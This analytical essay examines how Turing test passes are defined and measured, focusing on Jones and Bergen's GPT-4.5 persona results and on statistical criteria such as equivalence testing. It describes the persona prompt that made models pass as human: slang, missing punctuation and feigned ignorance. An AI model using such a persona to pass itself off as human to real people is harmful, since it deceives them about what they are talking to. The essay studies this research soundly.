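The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which require a computer to pass both a verdict test and a ranking test.

A trial involves three judges, three people and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four witnesses for two hours by text, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The judges then do two things:

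1. They say whether each witness is human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. They rank the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle one of its three, must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

Each requirement makes up for a weakness in the other. Judges may call all four witnesses human, so almost any computer would pass the verdict test if the judges were very trusting. It would still fail on rank if they found it the least human of the four. Conversely, a computer might pass on rank by placing above two dull human witnesses, but it would fail the verdict test if every judge was still sure that it was a machine.

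The ranking test is strict even for a computer that judges cannot tell from a person. If the judges ranked the four witnesses at random, independently of one another, the computer would pass only about 56% of the time, because it has to finish roughly in the top half of a group in which everyone is equally good. It would also have to pass the verdict test. If judges recognised people as human 67% of the time, as in the 2024 experiment, the computer would get the two votes it needs about three times in four. A computer that exactly matched people would therefore probably fail a single trial about as often as it passed, and perhaps more often.

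Repeated attempts would help Kurzweil. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer must pass. He can also call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he pays for them, though the foundation may refuse to hold more than two. The committee that runs the test will have to decide how to combine the trials, and its decision could affect the result as much as the two-hour interviews.

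### One machine on every scale

Suppose interrogators test a hypothetical machine in several formats. In 100 side-by-side games, they pick the machine as the human 35 times and the actual human 65 times. They mark themselves as uncertain in 20 of these games, and counting those as undecided leaves 53 right verdicts and 27 wrong ones. In one-at-a-time games, they judge the machine to be human 48% of the time and real people to be human 72% of the time.

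Finally, three judges follow the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Two of them call the machine human. All three judges rank it, giving it 2, 3 and 1, for a median of 2. The three human contestants have medians of 4, 3 and 2.

The right-hand column of the table shows the result expected for a machine exactly as convincing as people. The last two rows show a probability, because even such a machine could fail.

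| Measure | Calculation | Result | A machine equal to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, side by side | 35/100 | 35% | 50% |
| Degree of humanness, side by side | 35/50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Machine's rate divided by the human witnesses' rate, side by side | 35/65 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Identification ratio | (53 − 27)/100 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Degree of humanness, one at a time | 48/72 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (d'), one at a time | z(72%) − z(48%) | 0.63 | 0 |
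| Average rank, where 4 is the most human | (2 + 3 + 1)/3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Kurzweil–Kapor verdict test | 2 of 3 judges; 2 needed | Pass | 81% chance of passing |
| Kurzweil–Kapor ranking test | Matches or beats 1 of 3 people; 2 needed | Fail | 56% chance of passing |

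## What does it mean when a machine is taken for human more often than people are?

In Jones and Bergen's side-by-side study, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. That score passes a test that requires only a minimum of 50%. But interrogators who choose the machine that often must be reacting to some difference between it and the person, whereas a pass usually means that they can't tell the two apart.

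### The experiment

Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025 and published the full study, with an extra experiment, in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as a human witness, and was not told after each round who was who. The study covers 1,023 games. Interrogators could stop before the five-minute limit, and the median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

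Each interrogator met four machines: a baseline (ELIZA or GPT-4o), either GPT-4.5 or LLaMa-3.1-405B with a minimal prompt, and both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with a prompt that described a persona. Jones and Bergen had chosen these two models and this persona after trying seven models and five prompts in an exploratory study, so the scores are for some of the best combinations they found, not typical ones.

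They preregistered two predictions about the persona versions. The first was that interrogators would not identify the human significantly more often than chance. The second, stronger prediction was that they would do so significantly less often than chance. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
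|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona confirmed the bolder prediction in both groups. LLaMa confirmed it only with the Prolific participants.

### How much the prompt mattered

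The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions. The character never ended a sentence with a full stop, left out apostrophes, mostly replied in fewer than five words, and used slang such as "fr" ("for real") and "ngl" ("not gonna lie"), but not constantly. It did not know much about the world, did not pretend to, and did not try very hard to convince anyone that it was human.

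Both prompts contained recent news and practical details that a human player would know, such as what the Prolific study paid. The persona therefore added little information, but it raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

GPT-4o did not get the persona in this study. With a persona, it outscored people in the one-at-a-time experiment that Jones and Bergen published with two colleagues in 2025. The formats differ, but its 21% here is probably due more to the prompt than to any lack of ability.

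If a model passes only after researchers have told it how to behave, some of the credit seems to belong to the researchers. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, whose rules its programmer wrote by hand. They add that a developer could train the same behavior into a model, which would then need no prompt. This is a good defence of the result as a measure of what the whole system can do, but it doesn't show that the model knows what people find human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take".

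That limitation may already be out of date. In Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 reached parity using a character description it had mostly written itself.

### Students, paid participants and longer games

The students were better than the Prolific participants at identifying the human against all six machines. The difference affected LLaMa's result most. With the persona, LLaMa won 49 of 108 games against students and 90 of 139 against Prolific participants, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

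The persona's age is probably not the main reason for the gap between the students and the Prolific participants. A slangy 19-year-old would have stood out less among the students' human witnesses, since the students were 21 on average and the Prolific participants 39, but LLaMa's scores in the two groups were almost as far apart with the persona (19 points) as with the minimal prompt (21 points). Familiarity with chatbots doesn't explain the gap well either, because neither frequent use nor knowledge of language models consistently predicted accuracy. The students' common ground with their witnesses remains a possible explanation, though Jones and Bergen did not test it.

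For the longer experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games. Every game ran for the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona instead.

| Machine | Prolific participants, up to 5 minutes | Prolific participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, persona | 76% | 59% |
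| LLaMa, persona | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause the original result. They are right about the pass, because interrogators with three times as long still did no better than chance against either persona. (The 97% identification rate that Temtsin and colleagues obtained without a time limit was for a different model with a different prompt.)

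The excess over 50% looks less secure. All three scores were lower in the longer games. The change of model could explain the first drop, and the other two are small enough to be luck, but interrogators in the five-minute studies were also more accurate against LLaMa when games lasted longer. GPT-5's 59% was only just significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests, and LLaMa's 56% was not. Extra time may therefore shrink a machine's lead without letting interrogators identify it reliably.

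### The same scores under different criteria

The next table applies several criteria to four of the five-minute results. Every verdict counts as decided because Jones and Bergen made interrogators choose. The GPT-4.5 entries combine both groups.

| Criterion | GPT-4.5, persona | LLaMa, persona, Prolific | LLaMa, persona, students | GPT-4.5, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 72.8% | 64.7% | 45.4% | 35.5% |
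| At least 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Not significantly below 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Significantly above 50% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Not significantly different from 50% in either direction | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Degree of humanness | 1.46 | 1.29 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Identification ratio | −0.46 | −0.29 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Only LLaMa's result with the students passes the two-sided criterion, and it falls five games short of the plain 50% mark. GPT-4.5 with the persona, the most successful machine in the study, passes every criterion except the two-sided one.

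Taken literally, the rule that Segersven and Henttonen set for ChatGPT would fail GPT-4.5 for being picked as the human too often. So would the exact equality that Giunti required in the first version of the paper.

LLaMa's combined score of 56%, which is close to parity, is also misleading because it averages two different results. The students picked LLaMa as the human about 45% of the time and the Prolific participants about 65% of the time, so a different mix of participants could have produced any average between those figures.

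### Can a sound test give more than 50%?

Giunti's current rule sets a minimum for the machine's performance but no maximum, so a machine passes with any identification rate of 50% or lower. He wrote that GPT-4.5's score, if confirmed, would be the first experimental demonstration of a machine passing by his absolute criterion. His reasoning is consistent, because a machine that does better than people also does at least as well as they do.

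Giunti's degree of humanness is harder to interpret above 1. He wants objective criteria for how closely an AI's behavior "aligns with—or deviates from—that of a human", and a rising score can reasonably mean that the machine is getting closer to people as long as it stays below 1. Above that, the machine is taken for human more often than people are, and a further rise may mean that it is moving away from how people behave.

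Jones and Bergen regard a score significantly above 50% as stronger evidence than parity. A score near 50% might only mean that interrogators were guessing, but guessing can't produce 73%. Careless interrogators would have hidden part of the effect. If one in five had chosen at random, the rest would have had to choose GPT-4.5 about 79% of the time for the overall rate to reach 73%.

This is a sound statistical argument, but a score above 50% is stronger evidence that judges find the machine more believable than its human opponents. It counts against the claim that judges notice no difference between them, which a score of exactly 50% would suggest.

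Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine "should never 'outperform' humans" in a Turing test. They hold that the best possible score is 50%, so a higher one shows that the experimenters made a mistake. They apply this to the 2024 one-at-a-time experiment, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 correctly only 46% of the time. That was a poor example, because GPT-4 scored below the human baseline. The argument is stronger for side-by-side games, where people in the machine's place would win half the time on average.

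Even there, 50% is an average over many people. Some would win more than half their games because they are funnier or warmer than most, and that would not make the experiment faulty. GPT-4.5 played the same character in all 254 of its games, so the fair comparison is with one person who plays 254 times, not with a random sample of people.

A person who won 73% of games against other people would be unusual but not superhuman. If the result depended only on how convincing each witness generally is, that person would be more convincing than 73% of people. In practice, the luck of the conversation matters too. If luck accounted for half of the variation in how human people seem, and all the variation followed bell curves, the person would have to be more convincing than about 86% of people. We can't tell from Jones and Bergen's games how many people reach that level, because each participant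 was a witness only four times and always played against a machine.

The 50% ceiling also doesn't account for chance, since a machine exactly as convincing as people would score above 50% in about half of all experiments. In Rahimov and colleagues' own simple test, people chatted for two minutes with a single witness that was always a machine. When the machine was prompted to act human, 18 of 41 people (44%) identified it as a machine, so by their rule this experiment was faulty as well.

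A fault in the experiment could still cause a machine to be judged human more often than people are, so it is right to check for one. The simplest fault would be that interrogators misunderstood the task and picked the witness they thought was the machine. But then they would also have picked ELIZA most of the time, and they picked it in only 23% of games.

ELIZA's score also rules out widespread sabotage by the human witnesses. Suppose GPT-4.5 was only as convincing as people who were trying, and won every game in which the human lost on purpose. To reach 73%, it would have needed 46% of the human witnesses to lose on purpose. ELIZA would presumably have beaten those witnesses too, giving it a score of at least 46%, which is higher than its actual score. Dull witnesses are harder to rule out, because someone who gives short, bored answers may still seem more human than ELIZA and less human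 than GPT-4.5.

Rahimov and colleagues also object that participants in the side-by-side study did not have to pass a quiz on the rules, could not earn a bonus for a correct verdict, and switched between questioning and answering. They add that an interrogator who caught one machine might look for the same signs in the next and miss a machine that behaved differently. This could plausibly push scores above 50% if interrogators first learned to associate machines with stiff, formal writing and then met the slangy teenage persona. But in the 15-minute study each person was an interrogator only twice, and GPT-5 was still taken for human more often than people were.

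Their enhanced test addressed several of these problems. A tester questioned a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, both human players had to pass a quiz, and both earned an extra 50 cents if the tester was right. Testers identified the human in 22 of 31 games (71%) when the machine was prompted to act human, and in 27 of 29 (93%) when it was not. Incentives may well help, but the machine was Llama 3.2 1B, about one four-hundredth the size of the LLaMa that Jones and Bergen used, so the result doesn't show that better-motivated people would have identified GPT-4.5 as the machine.

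### Convincing and indistinguishable

Interrogators correctly identified the human in 27% of the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona, so reversing every verdict would have made 73% of them correct. Against ELIZA, interrogators were right 77% of the time. Their verdicts therefore separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as well as they separated ELIZA from people, but in the opposite direction. This means GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people, even though it was very convincing.

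The two words describe different things. A machine is convincing if interrogators tend to believe that it is the human, and the more often they do so, the more convincing it is. It is indistinguishable if their verdicts carry no information about which witness is which, and in a side-by-side test this happens only at 50%. The order of the machines changes with the quality being measured:

| Machine | Pass rate | Distance from 50% |
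|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 23 points |
| LLaMa, persona | 56% | 6 points |
| LLaMa, minimal prompt | 38% | 12 points |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 14 points |
| ELIZA | 23% | 27 points |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 29 points |

GPT-4.5 with the persona ranks first for convincingness but only fourth for closeness to 50%. The persona made it much more convincing but moved it further from 50%.

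Criteria that set only a minimum, such as Giunti's and both of Jones and Bergen's, test whether a machine is convincing enough, while the degree of humanness measures how convincing it is. A criterion for indistinguishability needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, like Segersven and Henttonen's. The identification ratio can be used to assess either convincingness or indistinguishability, because its sign shows which witness interrogators favored and its distance from 0 shows how well their verdicts separate the two witnesses.

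Jones and Bergen describe the logic of the test as "one of indistinguishability", and they acknowledge that being picked as human significantly more often than real people might count as a failure by that logic. They reply, correctly, that two real people would also differ in how often interrogators picked them, so a difference doesn't prove that a witness is a machine. But this defends the machine as comparable to a particularly convincing person, rather than as indistinguishable from the people it was tested against.

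Reversing the verdicts helps only an interrogator who knows which machine is in the game. Interrogators were right in 53% of all 1,023 games, so reversing every verdict would have lowered their accuracy to 47%. An interrogator who has never encountered the persona has no reason to distrust a first impression, and GPT-4.5 has a real advantage with that person.

Knowing how the machine was prompted could change that. Hager and colleagues print two conversations in which an interrogator asks both witnesses what they do in their free time. One witness likes hiking near San Diego and orders cheeseburgers without tomato. The other plays video games, uses "fr" and "ngl", and refers to a group of online entertainers as "him". Hager and colleagues don't say which one is the machine. Anyone who has read the persona prompt would probably guess the second, but other readers might find that witness more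 natural.

Hager and colleagues also tested whether software could find the human in 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games. The most accurate program, GPTZero, picked the human in 89% of the pairs. GPTZero is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. It estimated the probability that a human wrote each witness's messages, and the researchers took the witness with the higher probability as its choice.

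| Judge | Machines without the persona | Machines with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

The table gives the share of correct answers. The persona made both the two language models and the human interrogators much less accurate, but it barely changed GPTZero's accuracy. These live-chat transcripts show the same gap between software and people that Zhao and colleagues found in short written answers.

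GPTZero was right in only 59% of the ELIZA games, while both language models identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA's replies come from fixed rules, so they lack the statistical patterns of a modern model's writing. Without the ELIZA games, GPTZero's accuracy rises to about 93%. The best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have seen similar text in training, so they might do worse against the latest models. Still, the persona models and the people left different traces in these conversations, and anyone who claims that a machine is indistinguishable from people has to say which judges they mean.

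### What interrogators take for human

When explaining their verdicts, interrogators most often cited the witness's writing style (27% of games), and even a typo could be enough to decide them. In 23% of games they cited how the conversation went, for example that one witness kept avoiding questions. Many had only a feeling they could not explain.

Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators based them on how witnesses handled questions or what witnesses did not know. One interrogator noticed that a witness always asked a question back. Another chose a witness as the human because the witness did not know something that "any AI should know". These interrogators took ignorance as a sign of humanity, whereas Turing had expected interrogators to ask about chess and arithmetic.

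The persona prompt imitated that sign with an instruction not to know too much. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. Jones and Bergen report the accuracy of each reason for all six machines combined, so it isn't clear whether considering gaps in knowledge still helped interrogators identify machines with the persona prompt or mainly helped them identify the others.

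Interrogators seem to have pictured a human largely as the opposite of a chatbot. They expected a machine to be polite, correct and well informed, so they looked for someone casual who made mistakes. A person who wrote carefully and had good general knowledge would be at a disadvantage. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit the idea of an AI, rather than measuring humanlikeness directly. On this account, a machine can be taken for human more often than people are because real people often differ from other people's idea of them.

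An older model had also been taken for human more often than people were. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, asked 109 students to read transcripts of other people's one-at-a-time games. The readers called the best version of GPT-4 human 78% of the time and real people human 58% of the time. By the signal detection method, these figures imply that such readers would choose GPT-4 over a person in about 65% of side-by-side comparisons. The original interrogators had called that version human in only 51% of the same games. They may have been fooled less often because they could ask questions, but they also came from a different group of people than the readers.

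The readers each saw 50 transcripts, and their accuracy improved over the session even though nobody told them whether they were right. Many said they first took formal or correct writing as the sign of a machine, but later began to suspect misplaced slang and too much informality. A persona built on slang could similarly lose its advantage as people learn to suspect it, even if the model and its prompt stay the same.

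The persona might also work for anyone. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experimenter could test this by giving the persona prompt to half of the human witnesses. If those witnesses matched the machine, its lead would have come from the persona and not from anything that only a machine can do. If they still lost, the experimenter should next examine how consistently each of them stayed in character.

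## How many conversations does a verdict need?

GPT-4.5 with its persona won so many games that luck can't explain its score. Most results lie much closer to 50%, where luck matters more. A machine that wins 45 of 100 side-by-side games may be slightly worse than people at seeming human, or it may be just as good and have been unlucky.

The usual definition of a pass makes the problem worse. If a machine passes when interrogators can't tell it from a person, the experimenter is hoping to find no difference. Hayes and Ford wrote that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment like that. The mistake is called confirming the null hypothesis, the assumption that no difference exists. An experiment can provide good evidence against that assumption, but one that finds none may have been too small to detect a difference.

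### The true rate and the observed share

A machine's true pass rate is the share of games it would win in an endless series with the same prompt and the same kinds of people. Its observed rate is the share it won in the games actually played. If the true rate is 50%, the observed rate in 100 side-by-side games will typically differ from it by about 5 percentage points, and in about 95% of such experiments it will fall between 40% and 60%. Halving that typical difference takes four times as many games.

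A 95% confidence interval contains every possible true rate that a test at the 5% significance level would not reject. For results near 50%, it extends about 10 percentage points either side after 100 games, 5 after 400 and 2.5 after 1,600.

The simplest formula for the interval can give impossible values when there are few games and the result is lopsided. For one win in ten, it gives a range from −9% to 29%. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), which tests how well AI models imitate one another, uses Wilson score intervals instead, which give 2% to 40% for the same result.

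### Nine out of ten

Restrepo Echavarría's ten games each had a different interrogator, and nine interrogators correctly identified which witness was ChatGPT-4. He concluded that the machine had failed, and put the probability of such a result by chance at less than 1%.

If interrogators were guessing, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten right or wrong verdicts would be equally likely. Ten of these sequences contain exactly nine right verdicts. Ten right verdicts would be even stronger evidence against the machine, so a test should count that sequence too. The probability of at least nine right verdicts is therefore 11/1,024, or 1.07%.

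Giunti used a two-sided test, which also counts the equally extreme results of nine or ten wrong verdicts. This doubles the probability to about 0.021. The test therefore rejects parity with people at the 5% level but not at the stricter 1% level. At the 5% level, his range for the degree of humanness, from 2% to 88%, corresponds to a true pass rate between 1% and 44%.

The experiment is fairly good evidence that this version of ChatGPT-4 was less convincing than a person, but very poor evidence of how much less. The model could have been hopeless or nearly as convincing. One more wrong interrogator would also have changed the verdict, because the two-sided p-value would have been 0.11 and the result would not have differed significantly from chance.

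### One side or two

A two-sided test suits the exact equality that Giunti required in the first version of his paper, because a machine can miss that mark in either direction. His current rule sets only a minimum, so the one-sided figure, 11/1,024, fits it better.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test makes little difference here. Both reject parity at the 5% level and neither does at the 1% level, although the one-sided p-value is within a tenth of a percentage point of 1%.

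The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test could have mattered in the Finnish study, where Segersven and Henttonen used a two-sided test to check a one-sided prediction, that interrogators would do better than chance. If 22 interrogators had been right, 11 wrong and 3 undecided, the two-sided probability would have been about 0.054, and the model would have passed even though interrogators were right twice as often as they were wrong. A one-sided test would have given 0.027, and the model would have failed. Experimenters should choose between the tests before seeing the data, because choosing afterwards lets them halve or double the probability to suit the conclusion they want.

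### How weak results pass

If a machine passes whenever its score is not significantly below 50%, it can pass with a lower score in a smaller experiment. The table shows the fewest side-by-side wins a machine needs to avoid scoring significantly below 50% in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Games | Fewest wins that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 76 | 31 | 41% |
| 200 | 88 | 44% |
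| 1,000 | 474 | 47% |

A machine that wins 30% of its games in the long run would pass a ten-game test about 85% of the time. In Restrepo Echavarría's test, ChatGPT-4 was one win short of passing.

The row for 76 games matches one of Jones and Bergen's results. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games against Prolific participants, or 42%. The one-sided p-value was 0.09, so Jones and Bergen described the model as indistinguishable from humans in that group. If it had won the same share of 200 games, the result would have been significantly below 50%. Because the model failed against the students, the Prolific result looks more like a product of too few games than a real tie.

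The Finnish result is closer to parity but just as imprecise. The mean identification ratio was 0.03, and individual verdicts, scored as 1, 0 or −1, had a standard deviation of 0.97. With 36 verdicts, the standard error is 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. If an undecided verdict counts as half right, interrogators' true accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 68%. The upper end is close to the 70% in Turing's forecast.

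Jones and Bergen acknowledged in 2024 that an experiment can produce a score near chance because it has too few participants. Their ELIZA control only partly addresses this problem, because it shows only that the experiment can detect a large gap. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) uses another check. Its 50 judges read dialogues between doctors and either people or a simulated patient, and half the judges got a written hint about how to tell the difference. If the hint helps, the task can detect a fairly subtle difference. But neither check shows how large a difference the experiment could still have missed.

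Very large experiments have the opposite problem. If a side-by-side test had 10 million independent verdicts, about as many as the guesses in *Human or Not?*, a machine with a true pass rate of 49.9% would almost certainly score significantly below 50%. Yet it would win only one game fewer per thousand than a machine at 50%, a difference nobody would notice in conversation.

### Testing for a small difference

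An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the machine differs from people by at least a stated amount (the margin), and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains the method for a related problem, whether a compressed language model performs as well as the original. Its preregistration states that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

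The standard procedure, known as TOST, consists of two one-sided tests. For a side-by-side game with a margin of 10 points, it works like this:

1. Test whether the data rule out a true pass rate of 40% or lower.
2. Test whether they rule out a true pass rate of 60% or higher.
3. Conclude that the machine is equivalent to people, within 10 points, only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between 40% and 60%. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% chance of error at its end.

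A non-inferiority test checks only the lower limit, which is enough for a criterion such as Giunti's but not for a claim of indistinguishability. With either test, the experimenter must collect enough evidence to support a pass.

Suppose two experimenters test the same chatbot and both observe a pass rate of 45%:

| Games | Wins | Significantly below 50%? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 10 points? |
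|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18 | No | 32% to 58% | Not shown |
| 400 | 180 | Yes | 41% to 49% | Yes |

The usual rule passes the machine in the small experiment and fails it in the large one. The equivalence test does the reverse. In the large experiment, both results are correct because the machine is slightly worse than people, but by less than the margin.

None of the published side-by-side results in the next table comes from an equivalence test. The intervals are approximations calculated from the published figures, and the Finnish ratio is converted into a pass rate.

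| Result | Pass rate | 90% interval | No more than 10 points below 50%? | Within 10 points either way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona, both groups | 73% | 68% to 77% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5, persona, 15 minutes | 59% | 53% to 66% | Yes | Not shown |
| LLaMa, persona, 15 minutes | 56% | 49% to 62% | Yes | Not shown |
| LLaMa, persona, students | 45% | 37% to 53% | Not shown | Not shown |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt, Prolific | 42% | 33% to 51% | Not shown | Not shown |
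| ChatGPT 5.2, Finnish | 49% | 35% to 62% | Not shown | Not shown |

The first three results show that the machine was at least nearly as convincing as people. The last three counted as ties in their own papers, but they are too imprecise to support even that claim with a 10-point margin. No result in the table shows that a machine was indistinguishable from people within 10 points.

The best GPT-4 prompt in Jones and Bergen's public one-at-a-time test does meet this standard. It scored 49.7%, with a 90% interval from about 47% to 53%, which makes it equivalent to 50% within 5 points. But the 50% mark doesn't fit this format, in which people scored 66%.

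### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest difference the experimenter is willing to ignore, which is a judgment that can't be made by statistics alone. With a margin of 10 points around 50%, a machine counts as equivalent even if interrogators identify it 60% of the time. That may be acceptable when testing a game character, but not when a researcher wants to claim that people notice no difference. With a margin of 20 points, the lower limit would be 30%, the pass rate implied by Turing's forecast, and every result in the table above would be above it, including GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt.

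*BEAGLE* (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of equivalence margin. It describes a system that simulates students' work. The 71 judges gave 852 verdicts on whether samples were real and were right 52.8% of the time. The researchers called a margin of 0.3 negligible, and an equivalence test found the judges' sensitivity (d' = 0.15) to be within it (p = 0.038).

But with a d' of 0.3, an interrogator could pick out the human in about 58% of side-by-side comparisons. That is also close to the statistically significant difference of 0.34 between GPT-4 and people in the 2024 experiment. The simulated work may well be hard to recognise, but the results would not have supported a claim of equivalence under a stricter margin of 0.2.

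Data from people can make the margin less arbitrary. An experimenter could measure how much pass rates vary between groups of human witnesses, and treat a machine as equivalent if its pass rate differs from the human average by no more than those groups' rates typically do. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people notice that someone has altered an image to fool a computer, also supplies empirical limits. Such limits still need to be justified, because groups of people can differ a lot, and a margin that covers all of them may be too generous.

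Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this when testing whether language models can report on their own computation better than chance, and argues that it removes the researchers' discretion over the margin. The smallest non-inferiority margin is about 17 points for GPT-4.5, based on its 32 wins out of 76, and about 13 for LLaMa against the students.

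*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses the same calculation but warns against calling the result equivalence. A margin derived from the data shows which differences the experiment has ruled out, but not that the remaining differences are too small to matter. This is the better interpretation for a pass mark, since otherwise every machine would pass at some margin. The smallest margin is still worth publishing because it lets readers apply their own standard.

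### Calculating the number of games

To plan an experiment, the researcher also has to choose its power, the probability that it will confirm equivalence if the machine really is equal to people. A common choice is 80%. For a side-by-side test at the 5% level, the required number of games is approximately:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

The true pass rate, p, is assumed to be 50%. The 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 1.282 comes from the power, because a 20% risk of missing true equivalence is divided between the two tests. With a margin of 10 points, the calculation is 0.25 × 8.56 / 0.01, or about 214 games. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number of games.

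A one-at-a-time test needs more games because the experimenter has to estimate the human baseline as well as the machine's pass rate, and both estimates contain error. If both true rates are 67%, p(1 − p) in the formula becomes 2 × 0.67 × 0.33, and the result is the number of games for each group.

| Claim | 10-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side: within the margin of 50% | 214 games | 857 games |
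| Side by side: no further below 50% than the margin | 155 games | 618 games |
| One at a time: within the margin of the human baseline | 380 per group | 1,500 per group |
| One at a time: no further below the baseline than the margin | 270 per group | 1,100 per group |

A one-at-a-time test with a 10-point margin therefore takes about 760 games in total, more than three times as many as the side-by-side test. The groups of about 100 in the 2024 experiment were large enough to detect the gap between GPT-4 and people, but could not have reliably confirmed that a better machine matched people.

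These numbers are minimums because they assume the machine is exactly as convincing as people. If its true side-by-side pass rate were 47%, only 7 points above the lower limit of 40%, the experiment would need about 315 games to have the same power.

Jones and Bergen once suggested a more conservative requirement, that the machine do significantly better than chance or better than people. Experimenters then don't have to prove that there is no difference, and GPT-4.5 later met the requirement. But it is unsuitable as a general definition of parity, because a machine exactly equal to people would fail about 95% of the time or more, however many games the experimenter ran.

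### Many verdicts from one judge

The sample sizes above assume that each verdict comes from a different interrogator. *Normality and the Turing Test* treats the test as combining repeated verdicts from one judge with verdicts from different judges, but the two don't add the same amount of information. Running 100 games with one judge gives a good estimate of how often that judge identifies the machine, but very little information about how often other judges would.

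Suppose half of all interrogators recognise a machine 80% of the time and the other half only 20%, so the average is 50%. If an experimenter collects one verdict from each of 100 people, the result will typically be 5 points away from that average. If the 100 verdicts come from five people, with 20 each, the typical error rises to 14 points, because four of the five may happen to come from the half that recognises the machine more often.

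Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ (rho) is the correlation in correctness between verdicts by the same judge. Dividing the total number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of judges who, with one verdict each, would provide the same precision. In the example, ρ is 0.36 and the design effect is 7.8, so 100 verdicts give only about as much precision as single verdicts from 13 judges.

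A much smaller correlation can also matter. The virtual patient study had 20 items per judge and 1,000 verdicts in all. If ρ were just 0.05, those verdicts would be equivalent to about 510 independent ones.

In *BEAGLE*, each judge gave 12 verdicts on average. The published standard error of d', 0.087, is what 852 independent verdicts would produce, so the calculation seems to ignore any correlation between verdicts from the same judge. A correlation of 0.02 would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05 and undo the finding of equivalence. This would happen if judges' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, which is quite plausible.

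Segersven and Henttonen handled this better by calculating one score for each of the 36 interrogators and analysing those scores, instead of treating the 178 verdicts from the rounds as independent. The standard error of the mean was 0.09, about what 100 independent verdicts would have given. For the later analysis of clues, they used a model that allowed for repeated verdicts from the same person.

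Good experimental design can also prevent much of the dependence between verdicts. In the five-minute studies by Jones and Bergen, no interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona more than once, so its 254 verdicts came from 254 different people. The human witnesses played several times, however, so some dependence may remain.

### The uncertainty of a ratio

The degree of humanness in a one-at-a-time test is the machine's pass rate divided by the human baseline, and both figures have error. An experimenter who calculates an interval for the machine's pass rate and divides both ends by the baseline leaves out the error in the baseline.

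Suppose interrogators call a machine human in 20 of 40 games and call people human in 27 of another 40. The ratio of the two rates is 50% divided by 67.5%, or 0.74. The 95% Wilson interval for the machine's rate runs from 35% to 65%, and dividing by 67.5% gives a range from 0.52 to 0.96. This range excludes 1, so the machine seems to be called human less often than people are.

But the baseline could easily be 60% or 75%. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* uses a method called MOVER for scores built from several rates. Here, MOVER combines the intervals of both estimates and gives a range for the ratio of about 0.50 to 1.07. That range includes 1, so the experiment has not established that the machine is worse than people.

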